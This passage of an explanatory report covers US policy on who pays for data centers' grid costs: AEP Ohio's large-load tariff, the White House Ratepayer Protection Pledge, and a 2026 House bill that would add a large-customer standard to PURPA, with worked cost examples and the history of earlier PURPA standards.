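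A shorter waiting list does not show that household bills are lower. Some developers that withdrew may have taken real projects to other utilities, which would be a loss to Ohio if those projects could have helped pay for existing equipment. Experts told Utility Dive that it was too soon to know whether large-load tariffs were working as intended. Few have been in force for long, and their early-exit terms matter only when a large customer tries to leave.

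In November 2025 the Ohio Manufacturers' Association asked the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn the Ohio tariff, according to its *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025). The association argues that the tariff discriminates against heavy users of electricity and that utilities could next impose similar terms on factories. In March 2026 the Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the tariff, according to the Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

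The free-market Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) also calls for the court to reverse the tariff, and for rates that accommodate large customers able to adjust their use. This objection has some force because a data center that must pay for 85 percent of its capacity regardless of use has less reason to cut its demand when the grid is short of power, although doing so could spare the utility from building more. The tariff's one allowance is that a customer can reserve less capacity if it has its own generators and equipment that instantly cuts its demand when the generators fail.

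In August 2026 the commission ordered AEP Ohio to add further protections for other customers, as Ford (2026) reported in *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*.

### Laws in other states

In Ohio the utility asked for the tariff, but some legislatures have ordered utilities or regulators to act. The bill would have exempted states that had already done so. Maryland's SB 937, enacted in 2025, requires each investor-owned utility to propose a separate rate schedule for large customers, according to McWard (2026) in *Data Centers Electricity Payments*, a summary of state measures for the Vermont legislature. The schedule must keep residential customers from paying to connect large customers to the grid. The law does not cover cooperatives or publicly owned utilities.

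Minnesota's HF 16, also from 2025, requires a separate class for very large customers. Georgia's utility commission has a looser rule that permits utilities to charge these customers for the generation, transmission and distribution costs of serving them, and to set longer contracts and minimum bills. Because the rule includes generation, it can recover costs that the Ohio tariff cannot, but utilities can choose whether to use it.

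### How the pledge came about

In January 2026 President Trump said that technology companies should "pay their own way" for the electricity their data centers use. That month his administration and Mid-Atlantic governors also reached an agreement about PJM. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026), they wanted more than $15 billion of new power plants and a limit on what existing plants could earn in the capacity market. Data centers would pay for the plants built for them whether or not they used the power.

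Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House eight days later, on 4 March. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments:

- Companies will build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centers need and pay its full cost. Where possible, they will add extra capacity for the public.
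- They will pay for all the new lines and other grid upgrades required to serve their data centers.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether or not they use the electricity.
- They will hire and train local workers.
- They will work with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available during shortages.

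The second and third commitments are much like the terms of a large-load tariff. The first goes further than AEP Ohio's tariff because it covers power plants. Zhou and colleagues' forecast for Texas suggests that this could matter more to households than paying for grid upgrades.

However, the pledge allows a company to buy from plants that are "new or otherwise additive" without defining "additive". It also does not require the new plants to open before the data center does. If a data center started up three years before its power plant, it would raise demand, and other customers could pay higher wholesale prices until the plant was ready.

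Trump also signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) on 4 March, in which companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. This is stronger than the pledge itself, in which they agree to protect consumers from price increases. The proclamation made the pledge national policy, but it set no penalty for breaking it and still described the rate negotiations as voluntary.

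### Who has signed

The White House opened the pledge to utilities, developers and states on 23 July. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* counted 55 utilities, 106 electric cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors among the new signatories. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* web page now lists more than 300 organizations. Many are small rural cooperatives, and some are trade associations that neither sell power to households nor build data centers.

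All 23 governors are Republicans. The Democratic governors of Maryland and Pennsylvania had taken part in the January agreement on PJM, but their spokespeople told NOTUS that the White House had not invited them to sign the pledge. Their absence matters because the evidence of higher bills is strongest in PJM. Of the seven PJM states in the Union of Concerned Scientists' analysis of connection costs, only Ohio and West Virginia have governors who signed.

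Governors made a weaker promise than the companies did. In an addendum to the July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible" as governors. The pledge added little for some states. Missouri had already passed SB 4, a law based on a similar principle, and state leaders presented the pledge as proof that they had been ahead, according to *New White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge Mirrors Missouri's Landmark SB 4* (2026), a press release in The Missouri Times.

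The White House says the signatories cover 263 million people and 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Those figures describe the reach of the utilities and other organizations on the list, not how much of data centers' costs the companies have agreed to pay or how many households will see lower bills as a result.

### The case for a voluntary pledge

The administration chose industry commitments over new legal mandates, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*. A pledge is much quicker to put in place than a law, and the first companies signed little more than a week after the announcement. The pledge applies wherever a company builds, including in states that have no large-load tariff.

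Companies have their own reasons to keep the pledge. Many communities oppose new data centers, and a company known for raising its neighbors' bills may find it harder to get permission for the next one. *A Pledge for Power*, by CEBA, an association of corporate energy buyers, says the signatories had been helping to pay for the grid for years before the pledge.

Jeff Dennis, executive director of the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that the signatories added in July would help move the pledge forward at the institutions with authority to enforce its principles. A technology company can offer to pay a special rate, but a utility has to propose it and regulators have to approve it.

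Dennis was less sure about the promise to bring new power. Utilities disagree about whether their customers may buy electricity directly from a power plant, and some that signed the pledge may not allow it. In those places, a company willing to pay for a new plant could still have to rely on the utility to arrange it.

### Enforcement and evidence of compliance

The pledge has no enforcement provisions, deadlines or penalties, and it does not require companies to report what they have built or paid for. CEPR, a left-leaning economic research group, called it a "pinky swear". *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reported that some critics regard the signing as little more than a photo opportunity.

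The White House replies that everyone who helps set power prices has now signed, including the states. The state officials who signed are governors, and the commissions that approve retail rates are not on the list. In Georgia and Louisiana, whose governors signed, voters elect the commissioners, so the governor cannot simply tell them what to do. A commission can still make the promises binding by writing them into a tariff or approving a contract that contains them. The utility could then hold a data center to the minimum payments, as AEP Ohio can.

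The main evidence of compliance is a list of agreements in the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). In Indiana, the utility NiSource's agreements with Amazon and Alphabet are due to return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. In Mississippi, an agreement between Amazon and Entergy is said to bring customers about $2 billion in benefits. The developer Crusoe is powering a 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, entirely with its own gas plant and batteries.

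These agreements could benefit customers even if the pledge did not cause them. The White House published the list on the day it announced the expansion. Only the seven technology companies had signed before then, yet the White House credited the pledge with projects by Crusoe and another developer, QTS, and with a rate freeze by Georgia's main utility. The list gives no dates for the deals, so it does not show which ones the seven companies made after March.

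The agreements also differ in how much they cover. In Michigan, Google and Oracle will pay their full energy and capacity costs. The entry for Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, lists only the cost of connecting it, a small part of what the pledge covers. Checking whether a company has kept the pledge would require knowing how much power each data center uses, which new plants supply it, when those plants opened, and what the company paid for them and for grid upgrades.

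The first signatories' record in Ohio is a reason for caution, because a company can support paying its full costs in general and still argue before a state commission for a smaller share. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the settlement behind AEP Ohio's tariff. Little more than a year after the hearings ended, they promised to pay for power and equipment whether or not they used the electricity. They may have objected to particular terms rather than the principle, or they may have changed their minds as public anger over electricity bills grew. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, reported that the March signing had done little to reassure voters. The bill's supporters later presented the legislation as a way to write the pledge into law.

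## The subcommittee vote of June 2026

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a POLITICO conference on 10 June that he wanted to put the pledge "into statute". His committee had already written a draft bill and held a hearing on it. *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation* (Quiñones, 2026) reports that he and other House leaders had promised early in the year, after a push from the White House, to act on data center costs, although members of Congress still disagreed about whether the issue needed a new federal law.

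### The April draft and hearing

The discussion draft of the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 22 April and names no sponsor. It already contained the bill's central rule, that a customer seeking service for at least 100 MW at one site should pay the full incremental cost of the plants and lines needed to serve it. States would have to consider the rule but could reject it.

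On 29 April the Energy Subcommittee, which Bob Latta of Ohio chairs, held a hearing on the draft and six other bills. According to notes by the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, *House Energy & Commerce Energy Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), members of both parties said data centers should pay their fair share. They disagreed about whether the states could manage this alone. Republicans favored state tariffs, long contracts and faster permits for energy projects. Democrats wanted binding federal standards and more federal planning of long-distance transmission lines.

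Latta told the hearing that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others had found that data center growth reduces retail electricity prices. The laboratory's study had found only a correlation between lower prices and growth in total electricity demand. He also warned that the country would be 329,000 MW short of power in ten years. He reached that figure by adding 224,000 MW of expected growth in peak demand to 105,000 MW of power plants due to retire, but he left out any plants that will open in the meantime.

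The subcommittee heard from four witnesses: Nick Myers, who chairs Arizona's utility commission; Tom Falcone, president of the Large Public Power Council, which represents big publicly owned utilities; Nelson Peeler, a senior vice president at Duke Energy; and Whitney Muse, president of Muse Energy. All four said it would be unfair for the public to pay for upgrades that large customers need, and that those customers had shown they were willing to pay. Myers said Arizona's agreements charge large customers slightly more than the estimated cost of serving them, to help hold down everyone else's rates. Falcone thought the bills struck the right balance because they would make states and utilities consider good practices while leaving room for local differences.

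Myers also said that FERC-approved transmission charges reach the state as a single number, so his commission cannot tell which customer caused which cost. The bill would not solve this problem, so a state could adopt its rule and still have trouble applying it to transmission. Forecasting is also difficult, he said, because one developer may be negotiating in several places at once under confidentiality agreements.

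Muse wanted more federal grants and tax credits for transmission, which would spread the cost across all taxpayers. That could lower electricity bills, but the public would still pay for lines that data centers need.

Kathy Castor of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted to use the existing grid more fully. She said it runs at only 53 percent of its capacity and that greater use could save customers over $100 billion in a decade. Data centers could help by using less power at peak times. Falcone replied that many of them do not want interruptions and that the savings are too small to change their minds, but that he had found them willing to accept interruptions in exchange for a faster grid connection.

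Scott Peters, a California Democrat, generally supported the draft but said its exemptions were broad enough to remove any real requirement for state commissions to act. The draft exempted a utility if its state had already considered or voted on a comparable rule, whatever the result. Since most states were already considering or using large-load tariffs, the exemptions could have covered much of the country.

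Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full committee, was more hostile. In House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Opening Statement at Energy Legislative Hearing* (2026), he said he found it hard to trust solutions from the people who had caused the problem. He blamed Republicans for repealing tax incentives that would have helped finance new clean power. He called most of the bills small steps in the right direction but strongly opposed the FAIR Act, which would stop states from passing the cost of their energy policies on to customers in other states. The subcommittee did not take up the FAIR Act in June.

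### Introduction on 18 June

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June with Castor as co-sponsor. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction* (2026), Evans said Colorado's families, farmers and small businesses should not have to pay for power plants that AI developers need. The committee said the bill would write the pledge's principles into law, though it would not make the companies' promises enforceable, because each state could reject the rule.

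Siegel (2026) reported in *Committee sets vote on data center, grid bills* that the bill and the others scheduled for the same session were the first concrete proposals on data centers and electricity prices that Republican leaders had rallied around. Quartz reported that Castor thought Republican members had changed their minds because of "populist anger" in their districts. She said voters of every party were wary of paying more for electricity.

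In the same week, FERC unanimously ordered regional grid operators to plan for the demand from data centers and other large customers. Some members of Congress took this as a reason to wait. Castor pointed out that about a third of Americans live outside the regions those operators serve. A bill addressed to state regulators could also reach those people.

### The vote on 24 June

The Energy Subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on the afternoon of 24 June, according to *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). In such a vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and the chair judges which side has won. Nobody counts the votes or records how each member voted.

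The June 2026 vote took place in the Energy Subcommittee, and the bill still had to go before the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's notice, *Chairmen Guthrie and Latta Announce Energy Subcommittee Markup of Eight Bills* (2026), lists a subcommittee session, and House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 8 Bills, Subcommittee on Energy* (2026) confirms that the subcommittee met. Headlines such as Argus Media's *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026) can give the impression that the full committee voted that day.

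The subcommittee advanced seven other bills in the same session, according to Legis1, a legislative news service:

- The Load Forecasting Enhancement Act (H.R. 9332) would have federal and state officials work together on more accurate forecasts of electricity demand.
- The Affordable Innovation for the Grid Act (H.R. 9339) would have the Department of Energy study how new computer models could make the grid more efficient.
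- The Advanced Transmission to Reduce Rates Act (H.R. 9335) would support the department's work on transmission technology and make it easier for utilities to install.
- The High-Capacity Grid Act (H.R. 6633) would direct FERC to set a standard for the wires in new and rebuilt interstate lines, so that they could carry more power.
- The Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act (H.R. 6529) would require FERC to hold a conference within 90 days on how to shield households and small businesses from the costs of large customers.
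- The Expediting Generator Interconnection Procedures Act (H.R. 2986), which Castor sponsored, would have FERC write rules to connect new power plants and storage to the grid faster.
- The Pipeline Safety Authorization Act (H.R. 9338) would renew the federal pipeline safety program for five years.

Some bills approved by voice vote lacked firm support. Castor's interconnection bill passed that way, but Republicans said it did too little to prioritize nuclear and gas plants, and it was missing from the full committee's next agenda, according to *Committee sets vote on data center, grid bills* (Portuondo, 2026). The pipeline bill was also missing, because Democrats objected to giving the Justice Department more power to prosecute people accused of interfering with pipelines.

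### What the bill's supporters said

Republicans presented the bill as a way to protect households without slowing data center construction. Latta called its approach a "light touch" and said it would keep the United States ahead of China in AI (House Energy and Commerce Republicans, *Chairman Latta Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Energy Markup*, 2026). He also overstated the bill's effect by saying it would direct state commissions to establish large-load tariffs, when they would only have to consider the rule.

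Evans said that AI was not going away, so the United States had to choose between leading and giving ground to China, and that people also wanted to know who would pay. Leading in AI can conflict with protecting customers from the cost when utilities have to build quickly. If the data center companies paid for the new equipment, construction could continue with less risk to other customers' bills.

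Protecting households could also help the industry find places to build. Guthrie had said in the spring that opposition to data centers came from right-leaning communities as well as left-leaning ones, according to the Ripon Society's *EC Chairman Guthrie Warns Without Permitting Reform America Will Lose the AI* (2026).

Castor said she was glad that Republicans had "finally joined us", but she presented the bill as only a beginning. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Castor, 2026), she asked Congress to change how the country plans and pays for transmission, and to make more use of home batteries and smart thermostats to reduce peak demand. She also wanted technology companies to power their data centers with cleaner energy. The bill did none of this, but she argued that it was worth passing as a step both parties could agree on.

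Other Democrats also supported the bill. Doris Matsui of California called it a "no-brainer". Jennifer McClellan of Virginia said before the vote that she would support it as a first step but would prefer a law requiring data centers to pay, according to *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* (Portuondo, 2026).

### The industry's first reactions

Microsoft endorsed the bill in the week before the vote, and Google endorsed it the day before. Amazon was more guarded. Josh Weissman, who oversees data center delivery at its cloud business, said the company supported "the idea" and also asked for faster permits. Meta, Oracle and xAI, which had all signed the pledge in March, did not respond when Portuondo asked for their views.

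The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Microsoft and Meta, said on 22 June that it was still reviewing the details. After the vote, its chief executive, Josh Levi, said the coalition supported "the approach taken" by the bill and was committed to paying the full cost of the energy its members use, though the industry's position later changed. Endorsing the bill at this stage carried little risk because several of the biggest companies had already promised in the pledge to pay these costs, and the bill was milder than the other proposals before Congress.

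Manufacturers had more to lose. The Industrial Energy Consumers of America, which represents heavy energy users, warned the committee that the bill's definition of a large-load customer could include factories. According to Argus Media, the group asked for a rule limited to "large computational load" because its members compete with foreign producers and had not caused the recent surge in demand. Ohio's manufacturers had raised a similar fear about AEP Ohio's tariff, even though it applies only to data centers. The objection to the bill was stronger because its 100 MW threshold did not distinguish between a data center and a steel mill. However, a new steel mill that needs its own power plant can shift costs to households just as a data center can.

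Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch urged members to vote against the bill. Jim Walsh, Food & Water Watch's policy director, told Portuondo that communities needed comprehensive protections and that Congress should first halt new projects.

### Pallone's call for a moratorium

At the start of the session on 24 June, Pallone called for a national moratorium on AI data centers until Congress found a way to keep them from harming air, water and power bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House bill for one in the week of the vote. According to *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026), Pallone was the most powerful Democrat with authority over energy issues to support a moratorium.

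In House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), Pallone argued partly that families needed help now, "not in two years". He said that data centers' energy use had doubled between 2017 and 2023 and that electricity prices had risen 18 percent since President Trump took office in January 2025. He added that the pledge had no enforcement and that FERC's new order would take months or years to have an effect. The April draft of the bill would have been no quicker, since it gave states up to two years to decide.

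Some of Pallone's figures need qualifying. He said ratepayers had paid over $9 billion in a year for the electricity data centers need. He attributed the estimate to the Mid-Atlantic grid operator, but it closely matches the market monitor's estimate of capacity charges for 2025/26, and data centers pay part of those charges. He also said a Berkeley Lab report showed that data centers could use more than 15 percent of US electricity by 2030. That is about the top of the lab's range and well above its central projection.

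Besides electricity bills, he raised pollution from diesel generators, noise, and the approval of data centers without any study of their water use, even where water is scarce. A rule about who pays for power plants and lines would not address the other complaints.

Pallone also cited Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville, towns in his district that had sought their own moratoriums. Fourteen states had considered a statewide pause by late June, and the proposals had failed in seven, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026). A tracker run by the investment firm Interconnected Capital listed at least 122 proposed local moratoriums, 97 of them active. On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers, and by late July the state had become the first to stop issuing new permits.

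Castor did not support a national moratorium because she did not think the country could "just stop everything now". She said she understood why Pallone had called for one, since local governments in his district kept sending him resolutions against data centers. A spokesperson for Guthrie said a moratorium could slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China. In the spring, Guthrie had compared the idea to banning railroads in the 1880s. He argued that a Chinese railroad from Shanghai to Beijing would have made little difference to Americans, but that Chinese data centers would affect them "tremendously" if the United States built none.

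How much ground the United States would lose depends on how long a pause lasted. Pallone gave no end date, and Congress could take years to agree that data centers no longer threatened air, water or power bills. He said committee Republicans were investigating whether China was behind public opposition to data centers, a claim he rejected. He said the worried constituents he met in New Jersey were real people, not paid Chinese actors.

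A moratorium would affect household bills differently by region. In PJM, it would remove unbuilt data centers from the demand forecast and could lower the capacity price, which the bill's rule would not do directly. But a national moratorium would block projects in places with spare capacity, where a new data center can lower other customers' bills.

Pallone later softened his position. At a committee session on 20 July he said the country "may need a moratorium" if Congress did not set sufficient limits on data centers, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup* (2026). Later that month he told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he would first pursue pollution rules, siting standards and protections for ratepayers. His staff had spent four months questioning companies about their data centers' energy use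 and environmental effects. Democratic leaders did not back a moratorium either. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told union leaders on 14 July that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not said, "Don't build data centers."

### The November election and the Senate

All House seats were up for election in November 2026, and Pallone stood to chair the committee if Democrats won a majority. His threat of a moratorium therefore mattered to the industry even though Congress was unlikely to pass one in 2026. Siegel reported that Republicans hoped the bill would show voters they were responding to the backlash against data centers. In one survey cited by Broadband Breakfast, 75 percent of US adults lacked confidence that developers would pay for the infrastructure their data centers need.

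Two Republican senators were less eager to act. Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, told reporters on the day of the vote that data center legislation was not a priority, though he was happy to look at the bill. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, a former state energy regulator, said FERC's order gave Congress "a little bit of a breather" and predicted that Congress would probably do nothing before its term ended.

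Other Republican senators were more supportive. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, a member of the party's Senate leadership, liked the concept but said data centers had not become part of the energy permitting talks she was leading. Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted the Senate to take up the bill and said there should be no more data center development until Congress passed it. He also criticized the technology companies that had not fully endorsed it.

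Guthrie had planned a full committee vote for 1 July, a week after the subcommittee vote. The House was in recess that day, and the committee postponed the session, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *POSTPONED* (2026).

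## What the bill's text would have required

The bill would have added one paragraph to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which lists 21 federal standards for how utilities should set rates and plan their systems. The new paragraph would have made a rule for large customers the 22nd standard. State regulators must examine each standard in a formal proceeding but may refuse to adopt it.

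The new standard's wording determines how well it would have protected households in a state that adopted it. The older sections of PURPA set out whether a state would have had to adopt it.

### The full cost of upgrades

The text that Evans and Castor introduced, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have required a utility to set a large customer's rate high enough to cover the "full, incremental cost" of every upgrade that the customer made necessary, whether to power plants, transmission lines or the local distribution network. The rule would have covered both published tariffs and privately negotiated contracts. It would also have applied if the customer ended its contract early or stopped buying electricity.

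PURPA has included a weaker version of this principle since 1978. Its first listed standard, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, is that rates for each class of customers should reflect the cost of serving that class "to the maximum extent practicable". A state can meet that standard even if one data center shifts costs to the factories in its class. The bill's standard applies to each large customer separately, has no "practicable" qualifier, and covers equipment that a customer leaves behind.

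The standard sets only a minimum charge. In the earlier example, a data center adds $200 million a year in costs and pays $245 million. A state could adopt the bill's rule and still let other customers keep the $45 million benefit.

The text does not define "upgrade", "incremental" or "necessary", so a commission would have to interpret them, which would be hard in some cases. Suppose a utility has enough spare capacity in its plants and lines for one more 300 MW campus. The first campus to apply uses up that capacity and needs no upgrade. A second campus of the same size applies a month later and needs $600 million of new equipment. Read literally, the rule charges the second campus the whole $600 million and the first nothing, although both contributed equally to the shortage. A commission could instead split the cost between them, but it would have to justify calling the upgrade "necessary"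 for the first campus, which had already secured its supply.

Shared lines are harder still, because a utility can classify them as reliability projects. The bill has no test for when such a line also counts as an upgrade for a particular data center.

The rule would, however, reward data centers that can reduce their use when the grid is short of power. If a data center accepts non-firm service, which the grid operator may interrupt, the utility may need fewer new plants and lines, and the data center would pay for fewer upgrades. A fixed minimum payment such as AEP Ohio's gives data centers a weaker incentive to accept interruptions.

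### Security before construction

The second clause would have required a utility to obtain "financial assurances or contributions to cover the cost" before building an upgrade for a large customer. A contribution is money the customer pays toward construction, unlike an assurance such as a bank's letter of credit.

Utilities may prefer assurances because regulators generally keep equipment that a customer has paid for out of the rate base, so the utility earns no return on it. With a letter of credit, the utility invests its own money and earns a return, while the bank covers the loss if the customer defaults.

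The clause is stricter than AEP Ohio's tariff in that it does not exempt companies with strong credit, but it is less precise. The tariff specifies how much collateral a customer must post and which credit ratings count. The bill's standard does not specify whether the security must cover the whole cost from the first day, whether it can shrink as the customer pays, or whether a parent company's guarantee is enough. A state that adopted the standard would have to write those terms itself.

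### Which customers the rule would cover

The rule would apply to any non-residential customer with a peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site or campus. The April draft counted only facilities behind a single point of connection to the grid, according to *AI and the Grid* (2026), a memo by the majority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. A developer might have avoided that threshold by giving each building on a campus its own connection. The June text counts the buildings' combined demand.

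A developer could still stay under the threshold by spreading its load across separate data centers. Four separate 90 MW data centers in the same county would draw 360 MW in total, but none would meet the definition. AEP Ohio's tariff, which starts at 25 MW, would cover all four.

The definition in the bill as introduced included steel mills and other factories, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) narrowed it to facilities that use electricity mainly for computing and data storage. The substitute left the rest of the standard unchanged.

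The bill would also limit coverage to customers that request or sign a contract on or after the day it becomes law. A developer that applied before that day but signed afterward would be covered. A company with a contract nearly ready would therefore have a reason to sign before that day to avoid coverage.

Customers who signed contracts soon after enactment would meet the definition at once, but their state might take two years to decide whether to adopt the rule. The bill does not provide for reopening contracts signed in the meantime. State law and the contracts themselves would determine whether a commission could change them.

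### A campus that leaves after six years

Suppose a 300 MW campus needs $600 million of upgrades. The utility plans to recover the money in equal payments over 20 years, without interest, so the campus owes $30 million a year. The campus closes after six years, having paid $180 million. The other $420 million is a stranded cost, and the table shows who would pay it under different rules.

| Rule in force | The campus pays | Other customers pay |
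|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $180 million | $420 million |
| A 12-year minimum contract, with nothing owed afterward | $360 million | $240 million |
| The bill's standard, with security for the whole unpaid cost | $600 million | Nothing |

The first row assumes that the regulator lets the utility collect the unpaid cost from its remaining customers. That row would also apply in a state that considered and rejected the bill's standard, unless the state had its own rules.

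The two clauses of the standard depend on each other. If the campus belongs to a company with no other assets, the cost-recovery clause gives the utility a $420 million claim that it may never collect. Under the security clause, a bank or other guarantor has to pay. If the utility had accepted a guarantee for only half the original cost, it would receive $300 million, and other customers could still have to cover the remaining $120 million.

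A real utility would also earn a return on its unpaid investment. At the 7 percent rate used earlier, the return on the $420 million would be $29.4 million in the first year after the campus closed, on top of the $30 million payment. Over the remaining 14 years, the return would total about $220 million.

Other customers might lose less if a new company took over the site and started paying for the same equipment. The standard does not provide for a refund to the original customer in that case, so the utility could collect for the equipment twice, and the commission would have to decide who should get the extra money.

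### What states would have had to do

PURPA's procedure applies to state utility commissions and to "nonregulated electric utilities", mostly public utilities and cooperatives that set their own rates. Under the bill, each would have had to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date within one year of enactment, and to decide within two years of enactment.

After public notice and a hearing, the commission must decide whether the standard is appropriate for carrying out PURPA's purposes, which are to conserve energy, use utilities' equipment efficiently and set fair rates. The decision must be in writing, be based on the evidence from the hearing and be available to the public.

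A commission need not adopt the standard if it decides the standard is not appropriate. It can also decline to adopt a standard it finds appropriate, but then it must publish its reasons. The U.S. Code lets a commission adopt a standard only as far as state law allows, so the bill would not give a commission new authority to impose terms.

PURPA has no penalty for missing a deadline, but a commission that has not decided on a standard within three years of its enactment must consider the standard in the next rate case for the utility concerned. In the U.S. Code, this requirement applies only when a commission misses a deadline in one particular paragraph, but Congress put the deadlines for the standards of 2005 and later in other paragraphs. The bill would also have corrected the reference to include them all.

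Customers have some power to force a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court described the remedies in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), a ruling on whether PURPA was constitutional. Any person can ask a state court to order the hearing and a decision. The energy secretary, the utility and any of its customers can take part in the proceeding and later ask a state court to review the result. A court could make a commission consider the bill's standard, but PURPA would not entitle customers to have it adopted.

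### Exempt states and utilities

The deadlines would not have applied to a utility if, before the bill became law, its state had put the standard or a comparable one into effect for that utility, its regulator had held a proceeding to consider such a standard for it, or the state legislature had voted on one. The proceeding or vote would have counted even if it ended in rejection.

This exemption applies to each utility separately. AEP Ohio's tariff case would probably have exempted AEP Ohio, but not, by itself, the state's other utilities. The Maryland legislature's vote on SB 937 concerned investor-owned utilities, so it would not have exempted the state's larger cooperatives.

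The bill does not define "comparable". In the example above, a 12-year minimum contract leaves other customers to pay $240 million, while the bill's standard leaves them nothing to pay. A commission could reasonably call the two comparable, since both make a data center pay for its upgrades. If a court disagreed, the utility could still qualify for the exemption if the commission had considered something closer to the bill's standard before choosing the weaker terms. The exemption would therefore have excused many of the states whose tariffs had the largest gaps.

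Peters was right that the exemption left little of the requirement in states that had already acted. It removes the deadlines and the rule for missed deadlines, but not a separate PURPA provision that entitles any participant in a rate case to have the commission consider a federal standard. On a plain reading, a consumer advocate in an exempt state could still have raised the bill's standard in the next rate case, though the commission could have relied on its earlier decision in response.

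Congress had written narrower exemptions before. Under the 2005 standard for time-based electricity rates, an earlier proceeding or vote counted only if it took place within the previous three years. A similar limit in the bill would have made states revisit older decisions, though it would still have exempted most of the tariffs approved during the surge of 2025.

### The record of earlier standards

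Congress has used this procedure repeatedly since 1978. The table shows the main standards, with their deadlines and exemptions.

| Year | Standards to consider | Time to decide | Earlier state action that removed the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Cost-based rates, time-of-day and seasonal rates, interruptible service, load management, limits on volume discounts | 3 years | None, though commissions could rely on earlier findings |
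| 2005 | Net metering, diverse fuels, more efficient fossil-fuel plants | 3 years | Any before the law |
| 2005 | Time-based rates and meters | 18 months | Adoption at any time; a proceeding or vote in the previous 3 years |
| 2005 | Connecting customers' own generators | 2 years | Any before the law |
| 2007 | Energy efficiency, smart-grid investment and information | 2 years | Any before August 2005 |
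| 2021 | Demand response (cutting use at peak times) | 2 years | Any before the law |
| 2021 | Electric vehicle charging | 2 years | Adoption or a proceeding at any time; a vote in the previous 3 years |
| 2026 bill | Large customers pay for their upgrades | 2 years | Any before the law |

The best evidence about adoption concerns net metering, which credits customers with solar panels for the power they send to the grid. States began to pass net-metering laws in the early 1980s. By the time Congress considered a national standard in 2005, more than 30 states had adopted the practice under their own laws (Dotson, 2020), so those adoptions can't be credited to PURPA. The 2005 law endorsed a policy that most states already had, much as the bill would have done with large-load tariffs.

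The 1978 standard on volume discounts is weaker evidence. It discouraged rates that fall as a customer uses more electricity, unless the utility's costs fall too. States were supposed to decide on it by November 1981. In June 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court described such rates as "still common", but its source was a 1977 Senate report. This suggests, but does not prove, that many utilities had not changed their rates.

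National adoption figures for the later standards are harder to find, partly because states do not have to report on them. As passed in 1978, PURPA required states to report to the energy secretary each year on their consideration of its standards, but that duty lasted only about a decade and expired long before Congress added the standards of 2005, 2007 and 2021. The bill would not have renewed it, so Congress would have had no routine way to learn how many states had adopted the rule or why others had refused.

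### The Supreme Court's ruling in FERC v. Mississippi

Mississippi and its utility commission challenged PURPA in April 1979, a few months after it became law. They argued that Congress had no power to regulate these matters and that the law invaded the state's sovereignty. A federal district court agreed and struck down the challenged provisions, including the duty to consider the rate standards.

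States and utilities were divided. California's utility commission and Maryland were among those urging the Supreme Court to uphold the law. The American Public Power Association, Duke Power and several other utilities asked the Court to side with Mississippi.

The Supreme Court reversed the lower court on 1 June 1982. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five justices, reasoned that electricity sales affect interstate commerce, so Congress could have taken over the regulation of private utilities' retail rates entirely. Instead, Congress let states keep regulating as long as they considered the federal standards, which they were free to reject. A state unwilling to consider the standards could stop regulating utilities, though Blackmun conceded that this might be a difficult choice.

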